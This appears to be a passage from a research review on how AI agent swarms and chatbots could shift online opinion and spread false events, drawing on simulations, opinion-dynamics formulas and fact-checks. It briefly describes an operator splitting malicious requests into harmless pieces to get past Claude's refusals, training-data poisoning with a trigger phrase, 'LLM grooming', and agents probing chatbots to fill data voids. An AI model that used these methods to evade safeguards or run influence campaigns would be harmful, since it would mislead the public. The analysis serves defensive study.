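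Popular chatbots don't have this problem, because hundreds of millions of people choose to open one every week, some of them to ask about politics. In the invented calculation, if 1% of 100 million users discussed an issue with such a chatbot and 2 in 100 of those changed their minds, that would be 20,000 people, and platforms would have no fake accounts to find. A chatbot could also influence people without appearing to argue. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist at Northwestern University, gave Science News the example of a user who asks about dinner and is told that a dish is Kamala Harris's favourite.

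Researchers don't yet know whether an AI becomes more persuasive when a person has known it for a long time. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future work, because their follow-up measured how much of the effect of brief conversations lasted. To answer it, researchers would have to let people talk with the same agent for weeks, have only some of the agents argue for a position, and check people's opinions again several months after the last message.

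## Can a small share of agents shift the opinion of a whole network?

The estimate of 159 changed minds did not count anyone those readers went on to influence. People pick up many opinions from one another, so an agent that never changes its view could affect far more people than read its posts. In the standard mathematical models, if agents write a tenth of the posts, the rest of the network may hardly change its opinion or may come to agree with them completely, depending on how firmly people hold their initial opinions. In one set of simulated campaigns, the agents' side gained between 0.5 and 33 percentage points, but language models played the people. Experiments that put agents into groups of real people have dealt with much smaller matters, such as how to describe a shape.

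### Opinion as an average

Opinion dynamics, the study of how views spread through a group, represents an opinion as a number, such as 0 for complete opposition to a policy and 1 for complete support. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple rule in which everyone repeatedly replaces their opinion with an average of the opinions they see. Under fairly mild conditions the whole group ends up with one opinion, as Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*. Real groups seldom agree so completely, so in 1990 Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen kept each person partly anchored to their initial view.

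Now add agents. Let u be the first view, which for simplicity everyone shares, and let a be the anchoring, meaning the weight a person gives to that first view. A share p of the posts people see comes from agents that always express the view 1. The rest comes from other people, whose average view is m. The average post then expresses p + (1 − p)·m, and a person's next opinion is a·u + (1 − a)·[p + (1 − p)·m]. Opinions stop moving when this equals m, and rearranging gives the settled average:

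m = [a·u + (1 − a)·p] / [1 − (1 − a)(1 − p)]

Suppose people start out undecided, at 0.5, and one post in ten comes from an agent. If people give half the weight to their first view, the average settles at about 0.55. If they give it a fifth of the weight, the average settles at about 0.64. If they give it none, everyone ends up at 1, in full agreement with the agents.

| Share of posts from agents | a = 0.5 | a = 0.2 | a = 0.05 | a = 0 |
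|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 30% | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 1 |

The alarming result is in the last column, where even a 1% share of agents eventually shifts the whole network. With no anchoring, the agents are the only participants who never change their opinions, so everyone else drifts towards them. The share affects only the speed. At 10%, the average opinion reaches 0.83 after ten rounds, but at 1% it has reached only 0.55 by then and takes 69 rounds to reach 0.75. Nobody knows whether a round, in which people reconsider their opinions, corresponds to a day or a year.

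A complete lack of anchoring is not very realistic, because people have interests, experience and loyalties that persist when their feed changes. Most of the effect of a chatbot conversation fades within months, which suggests that something pulls people back towards their earlier views. But anchoring presumably varies by subject, and should be strong for views on abortion and weak for opinions of a newly prominent minister or guesses about what the neighbours think. Creating a false impression of consensus may therefore be a more realistic aim for an agent swarm than converting voters.

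The share p is the share of what people see, not the share of accounts. If 10% of accounts belong to agents and each posts ten times as often as a person, agents write just over half of the posts. If a thousand agents mostly read and answer one another, p is close to zero for everybody else. p also varies from person to person. In 2016 it was tiny for most American Twitter users and much larger for the few who saw most of the Russian posts.

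The formula also gives a stranger's post the same weight as a friend's, and it leaves out rival campaigns whose agents always express 0. Nor does it account for the possibility that people may ignore views too far from their own, which modellers call bounded confidence. Someone at 0.5 who disregards anything more than 0.3 away would not react to agents posting 1, so an operator would do better to have them post 0.7 first and move up later. *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), also lists "distancing", where contact with an opposing view pushes a person further from it. In that case the agents would reduce support for their own side.

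### Why a network can multiply a small push

A person in a network sees the agents' view both in the agents' own posts and in posts by friends who have read them. In the example with a = 0.2 and p = 0.1, the average opinion moves by only 0.04 in the first round but settles 0.14 above where it started, about three and a half times as far.

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) derive an equivalent formula for a case with no fake accounts, where an AI edits what people write, like LinkedIn's former "improve my post" button. They asked nine language models to polish human posts on contested subjects while preserving the meaning, and the edits usually shifted the posts' stance in one direction. For example, Google's Gemma 3 made posts more favourable to every subject in one set except atheism. Mathematically, such an editor acts like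 an "invisible neighbor" that every user has and whose opinion never changes.

They then ran their model on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users and 1.7 million follower links, with invented starting opinions. When 60% of the simulated users let Gemma 3 edit their posts on abortion, the average opinion moved by up to 8.9 times the average bias that one round of AI edits would add to users' starting opinions. The shift grew as users became less stubborn, as the formula predicts. It was largest when the two sides were almost equal in size and the AI favoured the smaller one.

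The platform may be the operator who sets the fixed view. Tsirtsis and colleagues rebuilt X's "Explain this post" feature from its published instructions and had Grok comment on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. On the pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's statements supported the post and 10% opposed it. On the pro-life posts, most of its statements supported the post and 4% opposed it. The difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers deleted one guideline, which asked for "based" insights that challenge mainstream narratives. The experiment shows how one line in a prompt can tilt what millions of people read, but it doesn't show that any of them changed their minds.

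### Ten agents and a hashtag

Equations treat the agents' influence as fixed, while simulations also let the agents decide how to exert it. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Southern California, simulated a small version of X with 50 accounts, all run by the same language model. Ten accounts had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election, and half of these users shared the campaign's politics. Each simulation lasted 50 rounds, and the researchers ran every version three times.

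In one version the ten agents knew only their goal, and in another they also knew who their teammates were. In the most organised version they met every five rounds to propose tactics, and a separate agent ranked the proposals and gave them the top five as a plan.

Knowing their teammates made most of the difference. When the campaign agents knew only the goal, 82% of their re-shares were of one another's posts. That rose to 96% when they knew their teammates and was 94% when they also held meetings. Ordinary users re-shared the average campaign post 0.75, 1.02 and 1.19 times in those three conditions. Orlando and colleagues conclude that a campaign can behave like a coordinated one without a central command. If that's right, an operator could let the agents decide more about how to run a campaign than is known to have happened in any campaign exposed so far.

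The paper describes this coordination as emergent, and its main text says the agents received no explicit guidelines for coordinating. But its appendix says the prompt naming the teammates adds "explicit instructions for coordination", so the agents may have been partly following orders. Even when they knew only the goal, though, 82% of their re-shares went to one another, so a shared aim by itself produced much of the pattern.

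The campaign's influence on the other users is harder to judge. The study measured the use of a hashtag, which, as the researchers point out, doesn't necessarily mean agreement. More than 80% of users who shared the campaign's politics adopted the hashtag within ten exposures, while opponents took much longer. More organised campaigns didn't draw more comments from ordinary users or a more varied audience. Campaign agents made up a fifth of all accounts, which would be a very large share on a real platform. According to the university's own report, *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026), the team later got consistent results with 500 agents. In the same report, researcher Luca Luceri said the threat is "already technically possible" but stressed that the study was only a simulation.

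### A campaign against ten thousand simulated users

The main experiments in *IO Factory*, by Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, were much larger. They put 1,000 campaign agents on a simulated platform with 10,000 ordinary users, so one account in eleven belonged to the campaign. A manager agent followed the results and sent private guidance, and the campaign went through ten phases, from reconnaissance to evaluation. The researchers ran each campaign 13 times and compared each run with one that had the same users but no campaign.

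Users held opinions on a scale from 0 to 10. Compared with the matching runs, the campaigns raised support for eating insects and trust in Russia by about 0.13 points each, and lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34 points. These shifts were very consistent but small, 1 to 3% of the scale, even though about half of the users had some contact with a campaign account. The team also ran the system with 100,000 users and 10,000 agents, but only to show that the software works at that size.

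This simulation is built so that opinions move. When a user comes across a post, a language model rates how relevant and persuasive it is. A formula then multiplies the persuasiveness by the user's trust in the source, a weight for repeated posts, an update rate and a few other numbers, and adds the result to the user's opinion. The researchers chose the update rate, and doubling it would roughly double the effect. Nothing in the formula pulls users back toward their original view, as anchoring would. In the campaign against public institutions, about 90% of the recorded encounters changed a user's opinion, which would be very surprising among real people scrolling through a feed.

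Olejnik and colleagues say their results don't estimate real-world persuasion. The simulation is more useful for following a campaign, since an analyst can trace any change in opinion back to the post that caused it. It can't yet show that coordination caused the shift in opinion, because the comparison runs had no agents. A thousand uncoordinated accounts with the same opinion might have shifted it just as much.

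### Eighty agents among two hundred

*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest shifts. The researchers simulated 200 Reddit users using real users' posting histories, and had them argue for 50 rounds about abortion, capitalism, feminism or Brexit. They then repeated the discussions with 80 extra agents that always argued against the initial majority view.

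The share of users against capitalism rose from 2% to 35.2%. Opposition to abortion rose from 7.5% to 20%, and support for Brexit from 8% to 29.5%. On feminism, the opposing side gained only half a point. The range in the paper's introduction, 12.5 to 33.2 points, leaves out the feminism result.

He and colleagues attribute the differences to the strength of the existing consensus, which they call weak for capitalism and strong for feminism. Their own figures don't fit this explanation. Without the agents, 89.4% of the simulated users ended up in favour of capitalism, the largest majority on any topic, compared with 79.5% for feminism. The language model that played the users may criticise capitalism more readily than feminism, whatever profile it is given.

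The experiments on abortion suggest a threshold. Adding 5 or 20 agents to the 200 users made no detectable difference, and the effect began at 40, or one account in six. But in a separate test with 50 users, a single agent raised opposition from 10.4% to 42.9% when every user saw its posts. The two results are consistent if exposure matters more than the number of accounts, as it does in the formula. If so, a real platform's recommendation algorithm would influence the outcome more than the size of the swarm.

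When the researchers removed the 80 agents after 10 rounds, opposition to abortion finished only 1 point higher than in a run with no agents. When they removed the agents after 30 rounds, it stayed 5.5 points higher. They think this suggests that a shift can sustain itself once enough people share it. That can't happen in the anchored model, where people drift back to their first view once the agents leave. The simulated users therefore seem to have been rather weakly anchored, and the alarming result depends on that. Real people who had talked to a chatbot did mostly drift back, although they had only one conversation and no friends who had changed their minds at the same time.

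### Conventions and committed minorities

Some choices, such as which side of the road to drive on or what to call a new gadget, have no right answer, and each person only wants to do what the others do. Researchers use the naming game to study how such conventions form. Two randomly chosen players each pick a word from a short list without consulting each other. They gain if the words match and lose if they don't, and then other pairs play. Nobody sees the whole group, but after enough rounds everyone may be using the same word.

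In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of language models play a naming game. The groups settled on shared words with no leader and no instruction to agree. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* highlights a more surprising finding, that a group could settle on a word its members were unlikely to choose individually. Testing a single model, as companies usually do before a release, would not reveal such a bias. Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always insisted on a different word, and a large enough minority of them could get the whole group to adopt it.

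Researchers studied committed minorities long before language models existed. *The emergence of consensus*, a primer by Baronchelli, gives them as one possible explanation for why attitudes to unmarried couples or same-sex relationships changed so quickly after seeming settled. In one standard model of imitation, a single individual who never changes their opinion can bring everyone else to it, as in the a = 0 column of the table. Shifting a group of people takes a larger minority. In 2018 Damon Centola, Baronchelli and colleagues had groups of people establish a convention in a naming game, then added confederates who pressed for a different one. The groups switched once confederates made up roughly a quarter of their members.

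A quarter is not a small share, and applying that threshold to politics would be risky. A player who changes a word in a game loses nothing and gets an immediate reward, whereas a person who changes their mind about immigration may lose friends. Group size may also matter, at least among models. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) examines that question, and *Group size effects in multi-agent large language model (AI) systems* (Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya, 2026) reports that the strength and form of collective biases varied systematically with the number of agents. A threshold measured in a group of 20 may therefore be wrong for a group of 20,000.

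Some models have more influence than others when they play together. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixed models in naming games across seven model families and found that the stronger model's word took over. The paper's explanation is that language models tend to repeat the most common word in their memory of past rounds, and larger models do this more strongly. This gives them an advantage because they are less likely to change their word, like the fixed agents in the formula. If the same thing happens outside the game, a few agents on a leading model could set the conventions for many agents on cheaper models without anyone planning it.

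### Do models give way more easily than people?

Agents could also shift a network by being too easy to persuade. On 12 November 2026 the Russian online newspaper Vek reported on a study in the journal npj Complexity by Mingmin Feng, Eric Hitz and colleagues at the University of Zurich and Corvinus University in Budapest. The researchers used data from two earlier experiments in which people considered energy policies (277 participants) or a switch to a new messaging app (284 participants). The questions gave the number of other people who supported the policy or already used the app. The researchers put similar questions to five language models. Overall, the models needed fewer examples of other people's choices before they made the same choice than the human participants did.

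The researchers used these results to simulate how a behaviour spreads through 18 real friendship networks of American teenagers, replacing more and more of the teenagers with agents. Across 155,520 simulations, more of the network adopted the behaviour as the share of agents grew, and even a fairly small share made a difference. Suppose a woman will back a policy once four of her ten friends do, and three already do. If another friend is an agent that needs only three friends' examples and has seen them, it backs the policy, and then so does she. The agent would have passed on the opposite view just as readily, because it wasn't campaigning for either.

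Vek cautions that the researchers calculated the spread mathematically and put no agents into real communities. The models answered structured questions about what they would do, but unlike people, they could not lose touch with friends by picking the wrong app.

The result may not hold for every model either. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) describes an experiment in which models were given a yes-or-no opinion, told what share of their peers disagreed and asked for a final answer. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o mini changed its answer when only a minority disagreed. An average over several models can therefore hide large differences between them. Both models are old, and the study doesn't cover how people behave.

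Several studies have found that models tend to follow the crowd. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports research in Science Advances showing that models adopt a popular opinion without being asked to. It also describes two later preprints suggesting that the same tendency can lead models to accept wrong answers and unsafe values. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) tests for herding with a method from Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose songs after seeing how often others had downloaded them. Agents pick items from a catalogue one after another, and each sees how many earlier agents recommended each item. The researchers repeat this in several separate "worlds". If the same item wins in every world, it is probably better than the others, but if a different item wins each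 time, the early choices decided the result.

### What a simulated public leaves out

Researchers who simulate a public mostly use language models to play the people, and these models have built-in leanings of their own. Probine and colleagues had groups of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families debate contested topics, scored the opinion in each post and checked which mathematical model of opinion change fit the scores best. The agents' opinions moved towards one another and stayed partly tied to their starting views, but they also drifted towards a particular opinion that depended on the language model and the topic, whatever views the researchers had assigned. Adding a term for this drift reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%.

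In the equations, this built-in opinion has the same effect as the "invisible neighbor" of Tsirtsis and colleagues. A simulated public therefore contains something like an agent with a fixed view before a researcher adds any campaign. A campaign that pushes in the same direction will look very effective, while one that pushes the other way will make the public look resistant. Comparing each run with one that has no campaign, as He and colleagues and *IO Factory* do, removes the drift that would have happened anyway, but the model may still accept some arguments more readily than others.

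The simulated users can also depart from their instructions. He and colleagues tested how well their agents took on the first opinions assigned to them. On a measure where 1 is perfect, agents with profiles scored 0.68, compared with 0.39 for those without. Profiles clearly helped, but many users still didn't take on their assigned opinions.

In *IO Factory*, a language model plans the campaign, writes the posts, chooses what users do and judges how persuasive each post is. All the reported results come from Gemma 4 31B, so one model's judgement of what is persuasive affects every step. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown the results would be the same with another model, and they recommend checking the model's judgements against those of people. Orlando and colleagues also used a single model.

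Simulated users also pay more attention than most real people, who have other things to do. A program chooses the simulated users, shows them posts and asks them what to do next, and they read what they are given. The simulations can show how agents might organise themselves, which detection methods are worth trying and which assumptions matter most, but they are a poor guide to the size of the effect on real people.

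### Groups with real people in them

Some of the general theory has been tested on humans. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite experiments and real-world data that support the Friedkin-Johnsen model, so it's reasonable to think that people partly average what they hear and partly stick to their first view. There is also evidence from humans that committed minorities can tip conventions. By contrast, the studies of simulated campaigns report no matching experiment with people.

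The closest test with people is in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put people and agents in groups and paired them at random for 40 rounds. In each round, both members of a pair described the same abstract shape in writing, then saw each other's description and a similarity score. Nobody told them which words to use. The researchers varied the share of agents from none to 75% and measured how similar the descriptions were at the end.

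A small share of agents didn't take over. When 12.5% of the participants were agents (3 in a group of 24), the group agreed 8% more closely than one made up only of people. The agents seemed to adapt to the people more than the reverse, although three agents are too few to be sure. When a third were agents, agreement fell by 23% because neither side fully adapted to the other, and at half it was still 14.5% lower. When three-quarters were agents, the group agreed well again, but it described things the agents' way. Final descriptions in these groups listed triangles and squares, while those in groups with 12.5% agents used words such as "rabbit" and "sit".

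The agents' vocabulary spread well before their interpretation of the shape did. When agents made up a third of the participants, they already contributed about 61% of the words in the final descriptions. People at first resisted wording they thought came from an AI, but accepted it as it became usual in the group. This resembles the false consensus that worries Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, though here nobody was trying to deceive anyone.

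Chen, Liu and colleagues also tried making the agents more stubborn, which is the closest their experiment came to testing a committed minority. When agents made up a third of the participants, stubborn ones had much more influence than ordinary ones over the concepts in the final descriptions, but the group agreed 9.6% less. A swarm of stubborn agents might therefore divide people instead of converting them, which would be enough for some operators. When a smaller model replaced the original, the agents had less influence, and the group agreed about as well as people do on their own. This fits the naming-game finding that stronger models lead weaker ones, although here the agents were influencing people.

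Describing a shape is very different from taking a political position, since the players had no prior loyalty to rabbits or triangles. In the formula's terms, their anchoring was probably weak, which should have helped the agents, yet a one-in-eight share still didn't win. But these agents weren't running a campaign. Field experiments could get closer to the real question. *Field Experiments of Social Influence and Contagion with AI-Assisted Bots* (2025), by Oda, Tsvetkova and colleagues, describes studies on Reddit, Wikipedia and DonorsChoose, a site where people give money to school projects. The studies test whether AI agents influence people less than humans do when the agents offer no convincing reason. People use those sites for their own purposes, and some of what they do there, such as donating, requires them to give something up.

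## How do false or staged events spread through news, chatbots and markets?

A false report of an event can affect people much faster than the arguments tested in the persuasion experiments, because someone who believes it may leave the house, issue a denial or sell shares before checking. Journalists and officials spread such reports when they repeat or deny them, and so do chatbots that read the web and programs that trade on the news. People started all the best-known cases, including false reports of a parade in Dublin and an explosion at the White House. Some of them used AI to make the pictures or help with the text, but there is no evidence that an AI agent decided to invent any of these events.

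### A parade in Dublin

On Halloween in 2024, thousands of people gathered around O'Connell Street in Dublin for a parade that didn't exist. A website called MySpiritHalloween had listed a procession that evening from Parnell Square to Christ Church. It named the organiser as Macnas, a Galway theatre company that had put on real parades in Dublin. The listing did well in Google searches, and people shared it on social media. The police eventually posted that no parade was planned and asked the crowd to go home.

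The site's owner, Nazir Ali, who ran it from Pakistan, apologised and told reporters it was a mistake. He said that people wrote the site's articles with some help from ChatGPT, so the many headlines that called the parade an AI invention went beyond the evidence. Google's ranking and the ads that earned the site money were automated, but a person published the listing without checking it, and other people told their friends.

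The Dublin crowd was far bigger than the 23 guests in San Francisco or the 50 in Manchester, although those events were real. Dubliners already thought a free Halloween parade was likely, they knew the organiser's name, and going took them an hour. A false listing works best when it describes something people half expect. Two months later, a crowd came to Centenary Square in Birmingham for New Year fireworks that nobody had planned.

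An agent told only to bring visitors to a website could produce a listing like this for every town in Europe and keep the ones that attracted clicks. It could also answer questions from worried parents about road closures, or set up a second site that seemed to confirm the first. Such listings are easy to check, though. Macnas could have told anyone who asked that it had no parade that night, and a search engine could look for an event on the organiser's own site before recommending it.

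### The burning carrier

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln. Pictures of a carrier in flames spread on X, Facebook and Telegram. US Central Command, which runs American forces in the region, replied on 1 March that the missiles "didn't even come close". One X post saying the ship had sunk had 8 million views by midday on 2 March, according to *Videos do not show missile strike on USS Abraham Lincoln* (Tuquero, 2026).

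AI helped produce some of the false pictures, but old clips with new captions also worked. In one clip, the aircraft had unrealistic shapes and the deck didn't match photographs of the ship. A second clip dated from June 2025 and may have been video game footage. NewsMeter's *Iran attacks US aircraft carrier?* traced another, which was AI-generated, to August 2025, six months before the war. Full Fact's *AI image of the USS Abraham Lincoln on fire shared online* identified a still picture as made with Google's AI tools because it carried the Gemini logo and SynthID, a hidden watermark that Google's software can read. In *FAKE Video Shows American Carrier On Fire After Iranian Missile Attack*, Payne (2026) found that people in September presented a clip that had been online since March as a new attack.

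Officials had to respond to the story. The US military denied it twice, according to Malashenko's *Video Does NOT Show Iranian Missile Striking Or Sinking U.S.S. 'Abraham Lincoln'* (2026), and then published photographs of the carrier at sea. Naval Today's *US shares photos of USS Abraham Lincoln at sea* (2026) reports that by then Iranian officials had stopped saying the ship had sunk and were saying it had "left the battlefield". A week later, an Iranian military spokesman called it "neutralized". In Anews' *Trump claims videos of burning USS ship, Middle East buildings are AI-generated* (2026), President Trump recalls asking a general why the ship "looks like it's burning down" and being told that nobody had fired a bullet at it.

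News editors seem to have done rather well. Reuters found that Western outlets had not widely picked up the Iranian claim (Cai, 2026, *Trump accuses Iran of using AI to spread disinformation*). Trump still blamed them, saying without evidence that Iran was working closely with the "Fake News Media" and that outlets which had generated the story should face treason charges, in a post archived by the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. The day before, the head of the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American broadcasters, had threatened to take away licences over coverage of the war. The carrier pictures didn't cause that threat, but they gave the president another argument against the press.

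Trump also said that the "kamikaze boats" Iran had shown didn't exist. Reuters had verified images, filmed from the Iraqi port of Basra, in which explosive-laden Iranian boats appeared to attack two tankers and kill at least one crew member. He called pictures of a rally for Iran's new Supreme Leader AI-generated too, and said the event never took place. News agencies, including Reuters, had published photographs of crowds in Tehran, though Reuters found no Western report of the 250,000 people he mentioned. Researchers call the advantage that fakes give people who want to deny real events the "liar's dividend". A PolitiFact guide to checking war footage warns readers against both fakes and false accusations of AI.

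It is harder to say who made the carrier pictures. The only trace of a creator Tuquero found was the name of an Instagram account that no longer exists. FDD's *Deepfakes on the Front Lines* (2026), a brief from a hawkish Washington think tank, says that networks linked to the Iranian government produced most of the war's fake videos and that Russian and Chinese accounts amplified them. It cites a New York Times count of more than 110 pro-Iranian deepfakes in two weeks, but the count doesn't show who made them. The brief also says AI agents make fakes easier to produce, but it doesn't link any of these fakes to an agent.

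### What an agent would add to a war rumour

*Iran Is Building the Disinformation Architecture of the Future*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, predicts that agents will produce false battle footage within minutes, before anyone can confirm the real events, and that fact-checking will become "structurally irrelevant". It says the carrier images reached millions of views before Central Command had drafted a denial. It gives no source for this, and the figure of 8 million views dates from the day after the denial. That figure could mean that the denial came too late or that people kept viewing the images despite it.

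The prediction is plausible for producing fakes. An agent could watch for an official claim, generate a clip that matches its details, post it with captions in several languages and offer it to reporters, much as Gaskell offered them its party. Fact-checkers caught several of the carrier fakes by finding older copies, but a newly generated clip would have no older copies for a reverse-image search to find.

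Checkers would still have other evidence. Malashenko noted that nobody had produced a sharper version of the clip or a view from another angle. An agent could fake those as well, but Robert Farley, a national security specialist whom Tuquero interviewed, pointed out that people on the carrier and on nearby ships would have seen an attack. Accounts from several thousand sailors with families at home are much harder to fake than footage of a fire. Editors are well placed to use this kind of evidence because they can wait an hour and phone someone, but people who don't wait will spread the story in the meantime.

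Platforms can act sooner than editors. On 3 March X announced that creators who posted AI war videos without a label would lose their share of advertising revenue for 90 days. This discourages people who post fakes for money, but, as FDD notes, a state spreading a false story doesn't depend on the payments. Platforms could also check every upload for watermarks such as SynthID. That would have caught the Google picture, but it wouldn't catch an old clip from a game or anything from an open-weight model whose operator had removed the watermark.

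### Invented newsrooms

A picture is more convincing with a news outlet behind it, and operators can invent the outlet. Anthropic describes an Iranian operator who made up a Farsi news brand as bait. The operator had Claude help build web pages that would deliver malicious software to visitors from Iranian internet addresses, and made some of the pages look like news. The scheme needed people to click, but they didn't have to believe a particular story. Claude refused nine in ten of the openly malicious requests but was less reliable when the operator split the work into small, harmless-looking pieces.

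The French agency behind about 70 fake news sites tried harder to look like the press. It gave its sites invented journalists, matching X accounts and more than 250 other accounts to comment on the articles. It also rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different countries. The Malaysian operation ran an outlet called Malaysia Pulse, which republished Russian and Chinese state reports after removing any sign of their source.

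False claims had a better start when real outlets published them. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's state media, used Claude to turn Moldovan news and social media posts into Russian articles. Several outlets then ran the same story, so it looked as if they had confirmed it independently. In one operation tied to Russian state media, Claude marked claims as unverified and the user told it to drop the warnings. One published text that Anthropic could match had about 2,000 views on Telegram, and other material was broadcast.

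An editor who counts how many outlets carry a story can be fooled by invented newsrooms, so it is more useful to check where the first report came from and whether the others add anything to it. Agents would slow that check, because they could run each invented newsroom separately, write every version in different words, and reply to a reporter's email in the name of an editor who doesn't exist.

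### Copies for machines to read

The Pravda network, which shares only its name with the Soviet newspaper, takes copying much further. It began in 2022 and has roughly 150 websites in dozens of languages, which publish almost no original reporting. Software collects, translates and republishes posts from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated the output at more than 3 million articles a year. Because hardly anybody reads them, the group suggested that they might be intended for machines, a practice it called "LLM grooming".

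Flooding the web with copies of a claim could affect a chatbot in two ways. If the chatbot searches the web to answer a question, more copies give the claim more chances to appear in the results it draws on. The copies could also end up in the text used to train the next model, though this takes longer and outsiders can rarely tell whether it has happened. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 documents planted in training data could make models of very different sizes produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Getting a model to repeat a false claim about the war in Ukraine is presumably much harder, because a great many other documents contradict it.

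Flooding the web with copies also suits an operator with limited means, because it is a cheap way to try to influence AI tools that other people built. Hanhijärvi (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation*, finds that Russian influence actors use AI tools available on the open market and can't devote significant resources to building their own.

### How often did chatbots repeat the claims?

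In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported a test of ten leading chatbots. It asked each one about 15 false claims the network had spread, phrasing each claim three ways: as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce disinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about 33% of the 450 responses, rejected it in 48% and gave no real answer in 18%.

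Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues got very different results later that year, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They audited four chatbots and found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation. About 8% referred to a Kremlin-linked disinformation site, most with a warning that the material was unverified or disputed. They concluded that there was little evidence of successful grooming. They argue that chatbots refer to these sites when a question falls into a "data void", a subject on which reliable sources have published little or nothing.

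Differences in the questions explain some of the gap between 33% and 5%. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either assumed the claim was true or asked for propaganda. Such prompts are a fair test of whether a chatbot can be misused, but a poor guide to what ordinary users see. The chatbots and claims also differed, so neither percentage applies to chatbots in general.

The two studies' results are closer on how often chatbots pointed to such sites. In NewsGuard's test, 56 of the 450 answers (12%) linked to false stories on the network's sites, while Alyukov and colleagues found a rate of 8% for references to Kremlin-linked sites. About 150 of NewsGuard's answers repeated a falsehood, so most of those had no such link. The network copies claims that are already circulating elsewhere, so a chatbot could have learned them from the original source. NewsGuard's test shows that chatbots repeated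 Russian falsehoods when pressed, but it doesn't show that the large number of copies caused this.

Later tests suggest that chatbots' answers depend heavily on how a question is asked. In a study published in October 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research group, put 300 questions in five languages to four chatbots. About 18% of the answers cited Russian state-linked sources, with the share rising from about a tenth for neutral questions to about a quarter for malicious ones. A citation isn't an endorsement, so this figure can't be compared directly with NewsGuard's 33%. In NewsGuard's regular test of chatbots on false news claims of all kinds, the share of answers repeating a falsehood rose from 18% to 35% over the year to August 2025. Over the same period the chatbots stopped declining to answer. Much of the change probably came from connecting them to web search,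 which lets them answer questions about current news using whatever is online.

Companies have since replaced all of these models, and newer ones may judge sources better, but the data void would remain. A few copies among the search results do little harm when fifty reliable reports discuss the same subject. An operator who invents an event in a small town, however, may own every page about it, leaving even a careful chatbot with no independent reports to compare.

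Agents would make data voids easier to find and fill. An agent could ask popular chatbots hundreds of questions, note where the answers were thin, publish pages on those subjects and then ask again to see whether the answers had changed. As far as researchers have described it, the Pravda network copies content without this kind of feedback. Agents that read the planted pages may also act on them, for example by booking a ticket or sending an email, where a person might ignore a doubtful answer. In the experiments on OpenClaw's background reading, planted posts ended up in an agent's memory.

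Chatbot companies can block known networks, but new domains are cheap. They would achieve more by treating a hundred copies of one text as one source, giving weight to who published a claim first, and letting the chatbot say that it found only one unconfirmed report. This last measure would leave more questions unanswered, which companies seem to have become less willing to accept.

### Six minutes on Wall Street

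At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, the Associated Press's Twitter account announced: "Breaking: Two Explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured". Hackers had taken over the account after sending the agency's staff emails designed to steal their passwords. A group called the Syrian Electronic Army, which supported President Bashar al-Assad, claimed responsibility. Within about three minutes the Dow Jones index had fallen roughly 143 points, or 1%, and the companies in the S&P 500 had lost some $136 billion in value on paper. The agency's journalists quickly said the account had been hacked, and the White House said Obama was fine. By about 1:13 prices had recovered.

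People stole the password and wrote the message. Many commentators blamed the fall in prices on trading programs, which is plausible because these programs can react in three ways. Some scan news and social media for words such as "explosion" and sell when they find them. Others react only to prices and sell when they drop. A third kind normally offers to buy and sell all day but withdraws its offers when prices move strangely, so each remaining sale pushes the price down further.

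The evidence doesn't show how much trading programs and people each contributed to the crash. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* (2016), by Tero Karppi and Kate Crawford, reasonably describes it as a product of the links between social media and trading software, but doesn't estimate the share due to each. The timing is ambiguous too. A program could have read the message and sold in a fraction of a second, but the worst of the fall took a couple of minutes, long enough for a person to do the same. Traders were also more likely to see the message than they would have been a month before, because Bloomberg had added Twitter posts to its terminals less than three weeks earlier.

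The fall was too small to trigger the exchanges' safeguards. American rules that had taken effect two weeks earlier stopped trading across the market only if the S&P 500 fell by 7%, and a fall of 1% was too small for exchanges to cancel trades as obvious errors. Sales made at the bottom therefore stood, and anyone who knew that the report was false could have profited. For example, someone who had bet $10 million on a fall would have made about $100,000 in three minutes by closing the bet at the lowest point.

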